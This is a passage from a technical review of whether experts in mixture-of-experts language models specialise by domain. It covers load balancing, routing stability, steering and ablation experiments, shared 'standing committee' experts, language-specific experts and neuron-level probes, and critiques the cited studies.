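Here $\overline{W\mu}$ is the average entry of $W\mu$. The penalty is smallest when all the entries are equal. The shared part then adds the same amount to every expert's score, which leaves the ranking of the experts unchanged. Balancing therefore trains the router so that whatever all the tokens in a batch have in common doesn't affect which experts it picks.

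In the invented four-expert layer, suppose all tokens' hidden states share the component $\mu = (0, 1)$. The router matrix turns this component into the scores −1, −1, 1 and −1, which favour expert 3 for every token. If training changed expert 3's row from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, -1)$, the shared component would add −1 to every score. Only the first number in the hidden state would then affect the choice of experts.

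The effect on domain specialisation depends on what each batch contains. Tokens in a varied batch share only the features common to text in general, so the router can still use medical features to distinguish between them. If the whole batch is medical, the shared features include those that mark the text as medical. If the router learns to ignore the features shared within medical batches and those shared within legal batches, it ignores the difference between the two subjects, though it can still sort tokens within each.

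Xi Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared part changes from one small batch to the next, and that this keeps the router from settling on informative directions.

Xi Wang and colleagues make strong assumptions. Real routers don't keep all their scores close to zero, and they learn to improve predictions as well as balance the load, whereas the proposition considers a router trained only to balance the load. The researchers therefore expect the effect to be partial. They suggest that it might explain the results of Qiu and others, but they trained no models to test this.

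Existing models offer some indirect support. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states of different tokens in a text become more alike in deeper layers, but the router's scores don't become correspondingly more alike after layer 11. The router matrix also responds less to the main shared direction than to the next two. Xi Wang and colleagues found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, whose developers balanced them without a penalty. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty, because those developers also used a different optimiser (the procedure that updates a model's weights) and Trinity-Mini's hidden states didn't grow more alike with depth.

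### Testing the batch argument on OLMoE

Lasy and colleagues use the same problem to argue for their superposed specialisation hypothesis. A sequence contains mostly text from one broad domain, so a small batch contains only a few domains. Load balancing pushes the router to spread the batch over all the experts, so text from one domain has to go to different experts and each expert ends up with text from many domains.

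Strict balance within each sequence is a good argument against domain experts, but it doesn't show that each expert handles unrelated things. Experts for commas, articles or common verbs would also satisfy that balance, because most documents contain these in roughly similar proportions. Balancing over small amounts of text might therefore favour experts for grammar and punctuation, the kind that Zoph and colleagues found in a model that balanced over two to four sequences at a time.

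The argument also depends on how small the batches are. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, which is about 0.00008% of its training data. But the variety of a random sample depends on its size, not on its share of the whole. Each batch contains 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and documents in the training data average about 1,300 tokens, so a batch holds text from roughly 3,200 documents. Muennighoff and colleagues shuffled the data, so these documents cover many subjects, and balancing over the whole batch wouldn't force any one subject to spread across the experts.

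The effect of the load-balancing penalty changes if each processor computes it only on its own share of the batch. Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE on 256 processors, so each processor's share was four sequences, or about a dozen documents of average length. They write that they compute the penalty "for one batch", which leaves it unclear whether they pool the token counts across processors.

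The arXiv expert shows how much this matters. Suppose one of a processor's four sequences comes from an arXiv paper, and one expert takes all of that sequence and the usual 12.5% of the other three. Its share of the processor's tokens is

$$\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.125}{4} \approx 0.34$$

That is 2.75 times the average load, so balancing separately on each processor would penalise such an expert whenever an arXiv sequence appeared. Over the whole batch, arXiv makes up only about 0.5% of the tokens, so the same preference would hardly affect the balance. OLMoE still has an expert that receives almost all arXiv tokens. Either the developers balanced over more than one processor's text, or the penalty, with its weight of 0.01, was too weak to prevent the preference.

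In either case, small batches can't be a general explanation for how OLMoE's experts divide text. OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b, the main model that Lasy and colleagues studied, so no one outside the company can make the same check.

### Whether upcycling explains Mixtral

The usual explanation for Mixtral's even routing is that its developers started all its experts as copies of one dense network. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that such experts begin at the same local optimum, a set of weights that small changes can't improve, and that this limits how different they can become. The explanation is plausible but depends on two things researchers haven't established.

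Muennighoff and colleagues cite Tianle Cai's *Mixtral from Mistral* (2023) for the report that Mixtral was upcycled. Neither they nor Xi Wang and colleagues quote a confirmation from Mistral AI.

The effect itself also needs explaining, because identical experts don't automatically produce even routing. A new router with random weights may already send certain kinds of text to some experts more often than to others, as Fan and colleagues' frozen routers did to a small degree. Something must therefore remove these initial differences or keep them small.

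Load balancing could be responsible. Right after upcycling, a layer like Mixtral's gives the same output whichever experts the router picks, so the router's choices don't affect prediction error and only load balancing changes the router. If the load were balanced within small batches, this would push the router to spread every kind of text evenly across the experts before they had developed useful differences. This is a conjecture, since it depends on how Mistral AI balanced the load.

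Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models that could test the upcycling explanation. One started from a dense model and the other from scratch, and both had eight experts with two active, as in Mixtral. Both were then trained with the same settings on the same 610 billion tokens. The researchers compared the models' performance. Comparing how they route papers, code and web pages would show whether upcycling alone makes routing less specific to a domain.

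### Routing settles early

What happens at the start of training matters because routers soon settle into lasting habits. Muennighoff and colleagues saved OLMoE at several points during training and ran the same web text through each version. For every token, they compared the eight experts chosen at that point with the eight chosen at the end. If $C_i^{(t)}$ is the set of experts chosen for token $i$ at time $t$, and $T$ is the end of training, then over $n$ tokens the agreement is

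$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|C_i^{(t)} \cap C_i^{(T)}|}{8}$$

After 5,000 training steps, or about 20 billion tokens, about 60% of the experts chosen in some layers, or nearly five out of eight, already matched those chosen at the end of training. (Muennighoff and colleagues describe this as 1% of training, but 20 billion tokens is closer to 0.4% of the 5.1 trillion total.) Two random choices would agree on one expert in eight, or 12.5%. After 40% of training, agreement had risen to about 80%.

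Routing settled sooner in later layers, and much more slowly in the first layer than in the rest. The choice of top-ranked expert also took longer to settle than the choice of all eight, so the set of experts was often stable before their ranking was.

In the eight-language model of Falke and colleagues, purity and utilisation likewise stopped changing after 25–30% of training.

If routing settles early in training, experts may be less likely to specialise in broad domains. At that stage, the model has probably learned more about common words and grammar than about law or medicine, so its hidden states would lead the router to sort tokens mainly by words and grammar. The feedback that Xue and colleagues suggested for OpenMoE would then preserve this sorting. However, stable routing doesn't show what the experts do, and their functions could keep changing after the routing settles.

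Removing the balancing penalty later makes little difference. Muennighoff and colleagues switched it off when they trained the finished OLMoE to follow instructions. Their measure of how unevenly the model used its experts, which had been between 9 and 15, rose by 0.04 for web text and 1.00 for GitHub, and fell by 0.24 for Wikipedia. The routing hardly changed except on code, which was well represented in the new training examples. They attribute this stability to the routing having settled early. This stage of training was also very short compared with the first, so the router had little opportunity to change.

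### More experts and more layers

In the main eight-language experiment, the number of experts fitted the number of languages exactly. Real text has no such fit, so Falke and colleagues also trained models with 32 experts on seven languages and models with 40 experts on eight. The amount of text over which expert use was balanced still mattered most, and the balancing method still mattered little.

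As the experts were split into smaller ones, from 32 with four active to 64 with eight and then 128 with 16, the configurations that predicted best had higher purity and lower utilisation. With many small experts, greater specialisation therefore seems to be worth a less even load. Models like Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, may gain more from loose load balancing than Mixtral, which has eight.

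In a deeper model, with eight layers and experts in every other one, purity differed greatly between layers. It was low in the first expert layer, however Falke and colleagues balanced the load. In the last expert layer, purity was higher than in any of their single-layer models, and the load was also very even. The router in the first expert layer could have separated the languages, because purity is measured only on tokens whose language is obvious from the token alone, but it divided the tokens in some other way.

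This isn't true of all first layers, since OLMoE's nearly exclusive arXiv expert is in layer 0. Falke and colleagues suggest that developers might vary the strength of balancing, or the amount of text used for it, from layer to layer, but they leave this for later work.

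## Experts that matter to one domain and experts that all domains share

Routing counts can't show that a domain depends on certain experts, so several groups have raised or lowered the weights of chosen experts in trained models, or switched those experts off. Their results are the strongest evidence for domain experts. The strength of that evidence depends on how the same change affects other domains and how a similar change to other experts affects the same domain.

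### One maths expert in each of ten models

Do, Le and Tran (2026) report in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* that all ten models they examined have domain-specific experts. The models range from 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and include OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b.

They start by looking for the tokens that matter most in questions from a field. Deleting tokens one at a time and measuring the change in prediction error would take too long, so they estimate each token's importance from a gradient:

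$$r_i = \| e_i \odot \nabla_{e_i} L \|$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector with which token $i$ enters the model, $L$ is the prediction error, and the gradient $\nabla_{e_i} L$ gives the effect on $L$ of a small change in each entry of that vector. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Do and colleagues call the top-scoring tokens, somewhere between 15% and 50% of the total, domain-specific and the rest common. An expert's score is

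$$g = f \times (d - c)$$

where $f$ is how often the router picks the expert in that field, and $d$ and $c$ are the shares of the expert's tokens that are domain-specific and common. An expert that the router picks for 20% of the tokens, 70% of them domain-specific, scores 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08.

This formula includes only one field at a time. A word such as "not" can be as important in a law question as in a maths question, and an expert that handled such words would score high in both fields. The score therefore can't distinguish an expert that is important only for maths from one that is important in every field.

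Do and colleagues then multiplied the router's weight for the single top-scoring expert by 3. They tested each model on a tenth of the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten answer choices. Accuracy rose in all ten models, by 3% to 45%. If the change were as likely to hurt as to help, all ten would improve about once in a thousand tries.

In a larger test they raised about 1% of the experts in four models for four fields. Average gains ranged from 1.5 points in one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B to 14.5 in gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, in per cent, and includes for comparison RICE, an earlier method that raises experts linked to reasoning, and ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of weights.

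| Field | Unchanged | Field's experts raised | Reasoning experts raised | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74.0 | 87.5 | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| Biology | 72.8 | 88.1 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Physics | 82.4 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| Chemistry | 50.2 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 79.8 |

The 29-point gain in chemistry may not come from experts specific to chemistry, because raising reasoning experts produced almost the same gain. The unchanged model may have had a general difficulty, such as getting stuck in long calculations, that any of the three changes relieved. In an example from Do and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b tries more than 20 numerical guesses on a competition problem and gives up, while the steered model finds the answer. As evidence for specialisation, gpt-oss-20b improved only when Do and colleagues raised the field's own experts, which increased its average from 63.4% to 67.1%. The two alternatives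 made it slightly worse.

Their trials of different settings for gpt-oss-20b on biology questions weaken the case further. Multiplying the weights of 20 biology experts by 5 raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%. Multiplying them by 0.1, which should remove most of those experts' influence, gave 77.0%, still slightly above the unchanged model. If biology depended on these experts, accuracy should have fallen. Raising the weights of 5, 10 or 50 experts instead of 20 made the model less accurate than it was unchanged.

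Do and colleagues didn't raise randomly chosen experts to see whether those would help as well. They also didn't test one field's experts on another field, so their results don't show whether the maths experts would have helped just as much with law. Their tests on what they call non-target domains used new questions from the same fields, taken from GPQA Diamond for biology, physics and chemistry, and from AIME, a competition, for mathematics. Accuracy rose there too, so the gains aren't tied to one exam, though some are tiny in absolute terms. The biology percentages for GPQA Diamond fit a set of 19 questions, so a gain of 5.3 points is one more correct answer.

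### Domain experts and driver experts

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) both raised and lowered experts' weights in Mixtral and in two models with many small experts, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. Their "domains" are tasks: identifying emotions in lines from the television series *Friends*, solving school maths problems, and answering questions from MMLU, which alone covers 57 subjects.

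They look for two kinds of expert. A domain expert is one that the router picks often and confidently for a task. If $A$ is the share of the task's inputs for which the router picks the expert, and $\tilde p$ is the expert's weight among the chosen ones, its score is

$$S = (1 - H)\,A, \qquad H = \text{average of } -\tilde p \log \tilde p$$

An expert's high score on one task is evidence of a preference for that task only if its scores on the other tasks are low, because an expert that the router picked for every input with a weight of 1 would score the maximum of 1 on every task.

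A driver expert has a large effect on the model's output. Hu and colleagues measure this effect by changing the router's scores by one unit and recording how far the model's predictions move. An expert can be both a driver expert and a domain expert. Together, the two groups account for only a small fraction of expert use. Most use goes to general experts, which have no clear preference for any of the three tasks.

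Hu and colleagues multiplied the router's scores for the selected experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8 before the softmax. The table shows DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Unchanged | Domain experts raised | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts raised | Driver experts lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 60.8 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 51.5 |
| School maths | 84.6 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 86.8 | 75.8 |
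| MMLU | 47.6 | 48.7 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

Scaling up the selected experts' scores helped and scaling them down hurt in all three models and on all three tasks. These results are more consistent than those from the biology trials with gpt-oss-20b. They are also a little surprising, because multiplying a negative score by 1.2 makes it more negative and so lowers the expert's weight. The method works as described only if the selected experts mostly have positive scores.

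The school maths figures for raising experts are doubtful and may contain a copying error. In each of the three models, raising the domain experts gave the same result to four decimal places as raising the driver experts, although lowering the two groups gave different results.

Lowering the driver experts reduced DeepSeek-MoE's score in school maths by 8.8 points, while lowering the domain experts reduced it by 3.3. The experts that the router prefers for a task are therefore not always the ones the task depends on most. On MMLU, words such as "what", "how" and "because" tended to activate driver experts, while "revolution", "hypertension" and "treaty" activated domain experts. Those last three words come from at least two fields, so even the domain experts here need not belong to a single field.

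Hu and colleagues don't report how changing one task's experts affected the other tasks. Their results therefore show only that the selected experts matter, which was already their criterion for choosing the driver experts.

### How much one expert supplies

Looking for a single expert that handles medicine would make more sense if most of a layer's output came from one expert. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in DeepSeekMoE, where the router picks six of 64 experts for each token. For every layer, they added the output of the highest-weighted expert alone to the hidden state after attention. They compared the result with the same hidden state plus the weighted outputs of all six experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity reached 0.95 in some layers.

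That figure is weak evidence about the experts, because the hidden state is added to both outputs before they are compared and may be much larger than anything the experts add. Suppose the hidden state is (10, 0, 0), the top expert's output is (0, 2, 0) and the combined output of all six is (0, 0, 2). The two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding the hidden state to each gives (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 100/104, or about 0.96.

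Prediction error is better evidence. When Chaudhari and colleagues cut the number of routed experts DeepSeekMoE used for each token from six to one, perplexity rose by only about 5% on English, code and French text. The top expert evidently provides much of the routed experts' combined contribution, although the model's two shared experts may have made up for some of the loss.

But the top expert differs from token to token. A router that sent nouns to one expert and verbs to another would produce the same result. Each expert's share of the tokens from one kind of text is more relevant to the domain hypothesis, and only a few experts received clearly more than the even share of 9.4% for any kind. Even those need not be domain experts, because they may receive a large share of the tokens from every kind of text.

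Pruning, which deletes experts permanently, can show how many a task can do without. The REAP study (Lasby and others, 2026) reports removing half of the experts for tasks such as code generation while keeping most of the model's quality on those tasks. The experts are therefore far from equally important for writing code. But this result doesn't show whether each field needs its own half of the experts or most fields need the same half. In the first case, a model pruned for code would do badly on law, while in the second it would do reasonably well.

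### Languages as a separate test

Languages are an easier case for specialisation than subjects. Bandarkar and others (2026) studied how mixture-of-experts models route the same texts in different languages. According to Lasy and colleagues, the study found that some models contain experts that are preferentially active on particular languages. Translations are a good control because they keep the subject constant.

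Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, went on to switch such experts off in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They first ran reading passages in ten languages through the model and measured how often the router picked each expert. Let $p_\ell$ be the fraction of tokens in language $\ell$ that reach a given expert. Among the experts that the router uses most for at least one language, they compute

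$$W_\ell = \frac{p_\ell}{\sum_{\ell'} p_{\ell'}}$$

and call the expert exclusive to language $\ell$ if $W_\ell$ exceeds a fixed threshold. An expert that receives 30% of the French tokens and 5% of those in each of the other nine languages has a $W$ of 0.30/0.75, or 0.4, for French. With no preference it would be 0.1.

"Language-exclusive" thus means a strong preference for one language. An expert with a $W$ of 0.6 for French would take 40% of its tokens from the other nine languages if all ten supplied equal amounts of text. The passages contain little except ordinary prose, so the measure can't show what else the expert does.

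Exclusive experts were most common in the early and late layers and scarce in the middle, where different languages used much the same experts. Chen and colleagues then prevented the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts in one part of the model at a time. They had the model solve maths problems in eight languages and recorded whether each answer was right and whether it was in the language of the question. The table gives both percentages for six of the languages.

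| Language | Correct, unchanged | Correct, early experts off | Correct, late experts off | Right language, unchanged | Right language, late experts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
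| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Chen and colleagues also measured how switching off one language's experts affected the other languages. Switching off the early experts lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on average in that language and by 1.2 in the others. Switching off the late experts lowered the share of answers in the right language by 33.9 points for that language and by 0.1 for the others. Switching off experts in the middle layers made little difference, except that removing the Swahili experts lowered accuracy in Swahili by 6.8 points.

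The role of the late experts is clearest in French. Without them, the model solved French problems as well as before but almost never kept its answers in French. In a separate test, it failed in a similar way even when it only had to reproduce a text in the same language. So these experts are needed for writing French, but not for the mathematics or for writing German. The early experts for Bengali and Swahili seem to be needed for understanding the question, because without them the model kept misreading the conditions of the problem.

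This experiment includes a comparison with other domains, which the studies of subjects lack. It also partly makes the other comparison, since switching off the German or Chinese experts had almost no effect on French, but Chen and colleagues don't match the groups of experts for size or load.

Unlike the other languages, English lost almost nothing without its exclusive experts, even though English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, have the most of them. Either other experts could take over, or the router sent English text to these experts even though they had no special function for it. Judging by counts alone, English would seem to rely on its own experts more than any other language does.

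Qwen3's training may have helped its language experts form, because it balances expert use over far more text than the training of ST-MoE, which had no expert for a single language. The result may not extend to subjects, because an expert for writing French may just be an expert for French vocabulary.

### The standing committee

The main evidence against specialisation in single domains concerns experts that are important in every subject. Yan Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, call a group of such experts a standing committee. They looked for these committees in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using MMLU exam questions that they sorted into nine fields, such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

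For each question, they recorded the weights that the router gives all experts in a layer before discarding the low-scoring ones, then averaged these weights over each field. They kept only fields whose routing was distinct enough to form a recognisable cluster. Within each field, they ranked the experts by average weight. An expert became a candidate if it was in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the fields (at least eight if all nine were kept), where $k$ is the number of experts active for each token.

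The last step compares the candidates by their average rank and by how much their rank varies between fields. A candidate stays out of the committee if another does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. Suppose expert A has an average rank of 1.5 and a variance of 2, expert B has 3 and 0.5, and expert C has 4 and 1. C drops out because B does better on both measures. A and B remain because A has the better average rank and B has the lower variance.

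The committees contained two to five experts. The table shows the committees that Yan Wang and colleagues present in detail, with the share each would have if the router weighted all experts equally.

| Model | Layer | Experts in the committee | Share of routing weight | Share if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11 | 3 | 60.7% | 4.7% |
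| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 6.3% |
| OLMoE | 2 | 3 | 43.9% | 4.7% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 2 | 29.7% | 3.1% |
| OLMoE | 16 | 3 | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 4 | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46 | 3 | 50.9% | 2.3% |

According to the abstract, the committee consistently captures most of the routing weight, but in these OLMoE layers it receives less than half. The groups are also small partly because the last step of the definition can remove experts that rank near the top in every field. The overlap between fields is a more direct measure of sharing. In OLMoE, the sets of eight highest-weighted experts for different fields had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87, or about 7.5 experts in common, compared with one expected by chance.

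DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts, which are meant to free its 64 routed experts to specialise. Even so, its router favours the same three or four routed experts in every field.

The biggest weakness is that, except where they state otherwise, Yan Wang and colleagues measured routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, and the model must always name an answer next. A router that responded only to the current word and the coming answer would choose the same experts at that point in all nine fields, even if it chose different experts for medicine and law in the middle of the question. They report some supporting evidence from C4, where passages don't share an ending, but the main results come from MMLU.

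Other measurements suggest that the committee is less dominant elsewhere in a text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's experts each received close to 12.5% of the tokens in web text, which is the share each would receive if tokens were spread evenly. An expert that ranked at the top throughout a text would receive far more. The members of OLMoE's committees are therefore probably chosen often at certain tokens, such as the end of a question, but not for most of what the model reads.

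The committee's membership also depends on how many experts are active. Yan Wang and colleagues repeated the search in OLMoE with different numbers of active experts and found a small committee each time. Of the original members, found with eight active experts, only 39% were still in the committee with six, 17% with four, and less than 30% with 12 or 16.

To find out what the committees do, the researchers listed the tokens that repeatedly activated committee experts in at least three fields. These included "Which", "What", "Suppose", question marks, and common words such as "the" and "in". Chemical symbols and financial terms, by contrast, went to many different experts. The researchers conclude that the committee controls reasoning and grammar while other experts supply specialised knowledge. The list is evidence that the committee handles grammar and question words, but it gives little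 reason to think that an expert which receives "Suppose" does any reasoning.

Yan Wang and colleagues also switched off the committee in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. With the committee of layer 26 off, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct. A model that had only lost its knowledge would still get about a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing. This suggests that the damage affected how the model produces an answer more than what it knows about any subject. They acknowledge that they didn't compare the effect with that of switching off random experts or other experts that are used equally heavily.

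A model can have a committee of experts that all domains share and still have experts that specialise in one domain. Suppose one expert gets 20% of the routing weight in both law and biology, and another gets 0.5% in law and 4% in biology. The first has a large share in both fields. The second gets eight times as much weight in biology as in law, but its share of biology is still small. The method of Yan Wang and colleagues is designed to find the first kind. It keeps only fields with recognisable routing, which presupposes that the distribution of weights differs somewhere between fields.

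### Taking part in a domain and serving only that domain

Lasy and colleagues argue that findings of apparent domain specialisation show that an expert takes part in a task, language or behaviour, but not that it does nothing else. They apply this argument to three results: pruning for code, experts that favour particular languages, and a study by Fayyaz and others (2026) in which switching off a few experts turned a model's safety refusals on or off.

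This objection to the idea of one expert for one field is correct, and it applies equally to the steering experiments. If raising an expert's weight improves maths results, the expert contributes to maths, but it may also contribute to many other fields. This is a real possibility because the committee consists of experts that matter in every subject. They will appear to matter in whichever subject a researcher tests, and the scores of Do and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues can both select them.

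The reply is weaker against claims about function. Requiring an expert to serve only one domain is a very demanding standard, and load arithmetic already rules it out for small fields such as OLMoE's arXiv papers. An expert could have many other uses and still be needed for French but not for German. Chen and colleagues found this kind of selective dependence. Without the French experts, the model could still solve maths problems in seven other languages almost as well. Those experts probably have other roles, but that doesn't explain the result.

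The pruning result also needs explaining if, as Lasy and colleagues hold, each expert handles many unrelated micro-domains. If the micro-domains that make up computer code were scattered evenly over all the experts, deleting half of the experts would delete the specialists for about half of those micro-domains, and code generation should suffer badly. It apparently doesn't, so either the important micro-domains are concentrated in certain experts or the remaining experts can take over from the deleted ones. Both explanations are compatible with experts that have many roles, but the first would mean that the roles are distributed with some regard to field.

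For subjects such as medicine and law, no result here shows the selectivity that Chen and colleagues found for languages. Do and colleagues could test for it with MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 fields. They could boost or switch off their maths experts, measure the model's results in maths and law, and repeat this with randomly chosen experts that are used equally often. If only the changes to the maths experts affected the maths results, and those changes did not affect the law results, the reply that experts have other roles would no longer be enough.

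## Experts as specialists in narrow operations

An expert can be useful in a field without covering the whole field if it performs one small operation that texts in the field often require. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most experts carry out narrow tasks of this kind, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They consider the two older accounts, in which experts specialise in broad fields or in types of words, incomplete. The router might pick a bracket-closing expert far more often for arXiv papers than for novels, even though the expert would contain no mathematics.

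Word lists such as those for OpenMoE describe the tokens that go into an expert. Herbst and colleagues also examine what the expert adds to the hidden state and which next words this makes more likely. On their account, an expert may receive a wide mixture of tokens and still perform a single operation.

### Neurons that respond to one concept

An expert turns the hidden state into an intermediate vector before it produces its output. The entries of that vector are the expert's neurons, and an OLMoE expert has 1,024 of them. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Neurons in dense models are often polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Herbst and colleagues expected sparse routing to reduce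 the pressure towards superposition.

They tested six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 from LaTeX (such as subscripts and numerators), 20 from computer code (such as loops and comments), and 10 surface properties, such as starting with a capital letter. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, split equally between examples and counterexamples. In each expert, or each feed-forward network of a dense model, they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between the two groups. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from those neurons alone, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 64. If the classifier succeeds with $k = 1$, the concept has its own neuron.

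They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision $p$ (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right) and recall $r$ (the share of true examples that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

Each concept's score is the best result found anywhere in the model. With a single neuron, the mixture-of-experts models often had nearly perfect scores, while the dense models scored clearly lower and caught up only as $k$ grew. The pattern held for all four groups of concepts. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about the same total number of parameters and seven times as many active ones, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Among the mixture-of-experts models, those that activate a smaller fraction of their experts scored higher, and Mixtral scored lowest.

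*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction. Mixture-of-experts models showed less superposition than dense models with equal numbers of active and total parameters, with a gradual change as routing became sparser.

However, taking the best score from any expert in a model favours the sparser models, because they have more experts and so more chances of a high score.

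| Model | Share of experts active | Experts or networks to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models | – | 16–36 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 |

The models with sparser routing also offer a larger choice of experts, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Mixtral was probably upcycled, which is another possible reason for its low scores. Chance also affects scores more in the sparser models, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router sends to it. The average OLMoE expert receives about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, and a quarter of those, about 156, are used for the test. The test uses about 78 tokens for the average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 1,250 for a dense model.

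The same restriction can raise the scores in another way. If 95% of the sampled tokens that the router sends to an expert are nouns, a classifier that always answers "noun" has an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. The paper does not mention rebalancing the examples and counterexamples after the router's selection. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the router's sorting rather than from cleaner neurons.

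A high score also doesn't prove that a neuron responds to nothing else. A neuron that responded to both closing brackets and drug names would score well on a test for brackets, since few of the counterexamples would be drug names. The probes show that many concepts have a neuron that detects them well, but a "monosemantic" neuron must also respond only to that concept.

Herbst and colleagues then argue that if an expert consists mostly of monosemantic (single-concept) neurons, and the router activates it only for a related family of inputs, its output as a whole should amount to one task. The argument depends mainly on the second condition. An expert with 1,024 perfectly monosemantic neurons could have some neurons for brackets and others for drug names, and cleaner neurons would make it easier to keep the two jobs apart. The dispute is over whether an expert's inputs really are one family.

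### Labels from the strongest effects

Herbst and colleagues next had a language model describe about 1,100 experts, which were nearly all of those in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of ERNIE-4.5. They sampled about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens, or 2 million tokens in total, taking each passage at random from a different document in the Pile.

For each expert they needed the passages in which it was most active. The router's weight alone is a poor guide, because an expert may get a high weight and still return a vector close to zero. They therefore measured the length of what the expert actually adds to the hidden state. With $g_i(x)$ for the weight of expert $i$ on token $x$ and $E_i(x)$ for its output, a passage $s$ scores

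$$\max_{x \in s} \; g_i(x)\, \| E_i(x) \|$$

so that one strong token is enough to put a passage at the top. An expert with weight 0.2 and an output of length 10 counts for 2, and another with weight 0.5 and an output of length 1 counts for only 0.5.

They kept the 40 highest-scoring passages for each expert and gave 20 of them to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with the expert's tokens marked. They also gave Gemini the three next tokens that the expert promoted most at its strongest points. These came from the logit lens, a method that multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token. Gemini then wrote a one-sentence label of 3 to 12 words.

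A second run of the same model tested the label. It received 10 more of the expert's top passages and 10 from other experts in the layer, and decided whether the marked tokens in each one fitted the label. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. Accepting every passage would give a score of 0.67, because recall would be 1 and precision 0.5. A score of 0.8 could mean that the model accepted eight of the expert's 10 passages and two of the 10 from other experts.

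Herbst and colleagues think that sparser routing makes experts easier to label, and they attribute ERNIE-4.5's lower, more variable scores to its denser routing. Three models are weak evidence for such a trend, and by their figures ERNIE-4.5 activates a smaller fraction of its experts (6 of 66) than OLMoE does (8 of 64).

The more serious limit is that the label and its test both come from the same 40 passages. The average OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens, about 250,000 in this sample, whereas 40 passages contain at most 1,280. A good score therefore means that the label describes the expert's behaviour on the roughly half a per cent of its tokens where its effects are strongest. If an expert had one job with strong effects and five with weaker ones, the procedure would find the first and give it a high score. Lasy and colleagues argue that experts do handle several unrelated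 things.

Herbst and colleagues also examined five labels that failed, with scores between 0.18 and 0.46. Where they give precision and recall separately, the labels were too narrow, so the scorer rejected most of the passages it should have accepted. One label described a field when the expert had a more general function. It said that an expert in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B handled philosophical, legal or logical propositions, apparently because a few of the expert's passages mentioned Murphy's Law and Socrates. The expert was active on explanations and causal reasoning on any topic, including technical and everyday ones.

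### Four kinds of role

Herbst and colleagues sort the labels into four kinds of role and give a main example of each.

| Role | Expert | Where it is active | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological (word parts) | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical endings, such as "amine" in "glutamine" | Word pieces such as "iaz", "endar" and "uba" |
| Syntactic (grammar) | ERNIE-4.5, layer 15, expert 0 | Conjunctions, such as "and" in "boots and the like" | "alike", "like" |
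| Semantic (subject matter) | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Legal and patent documents | "patents", "applications", "inventor" |
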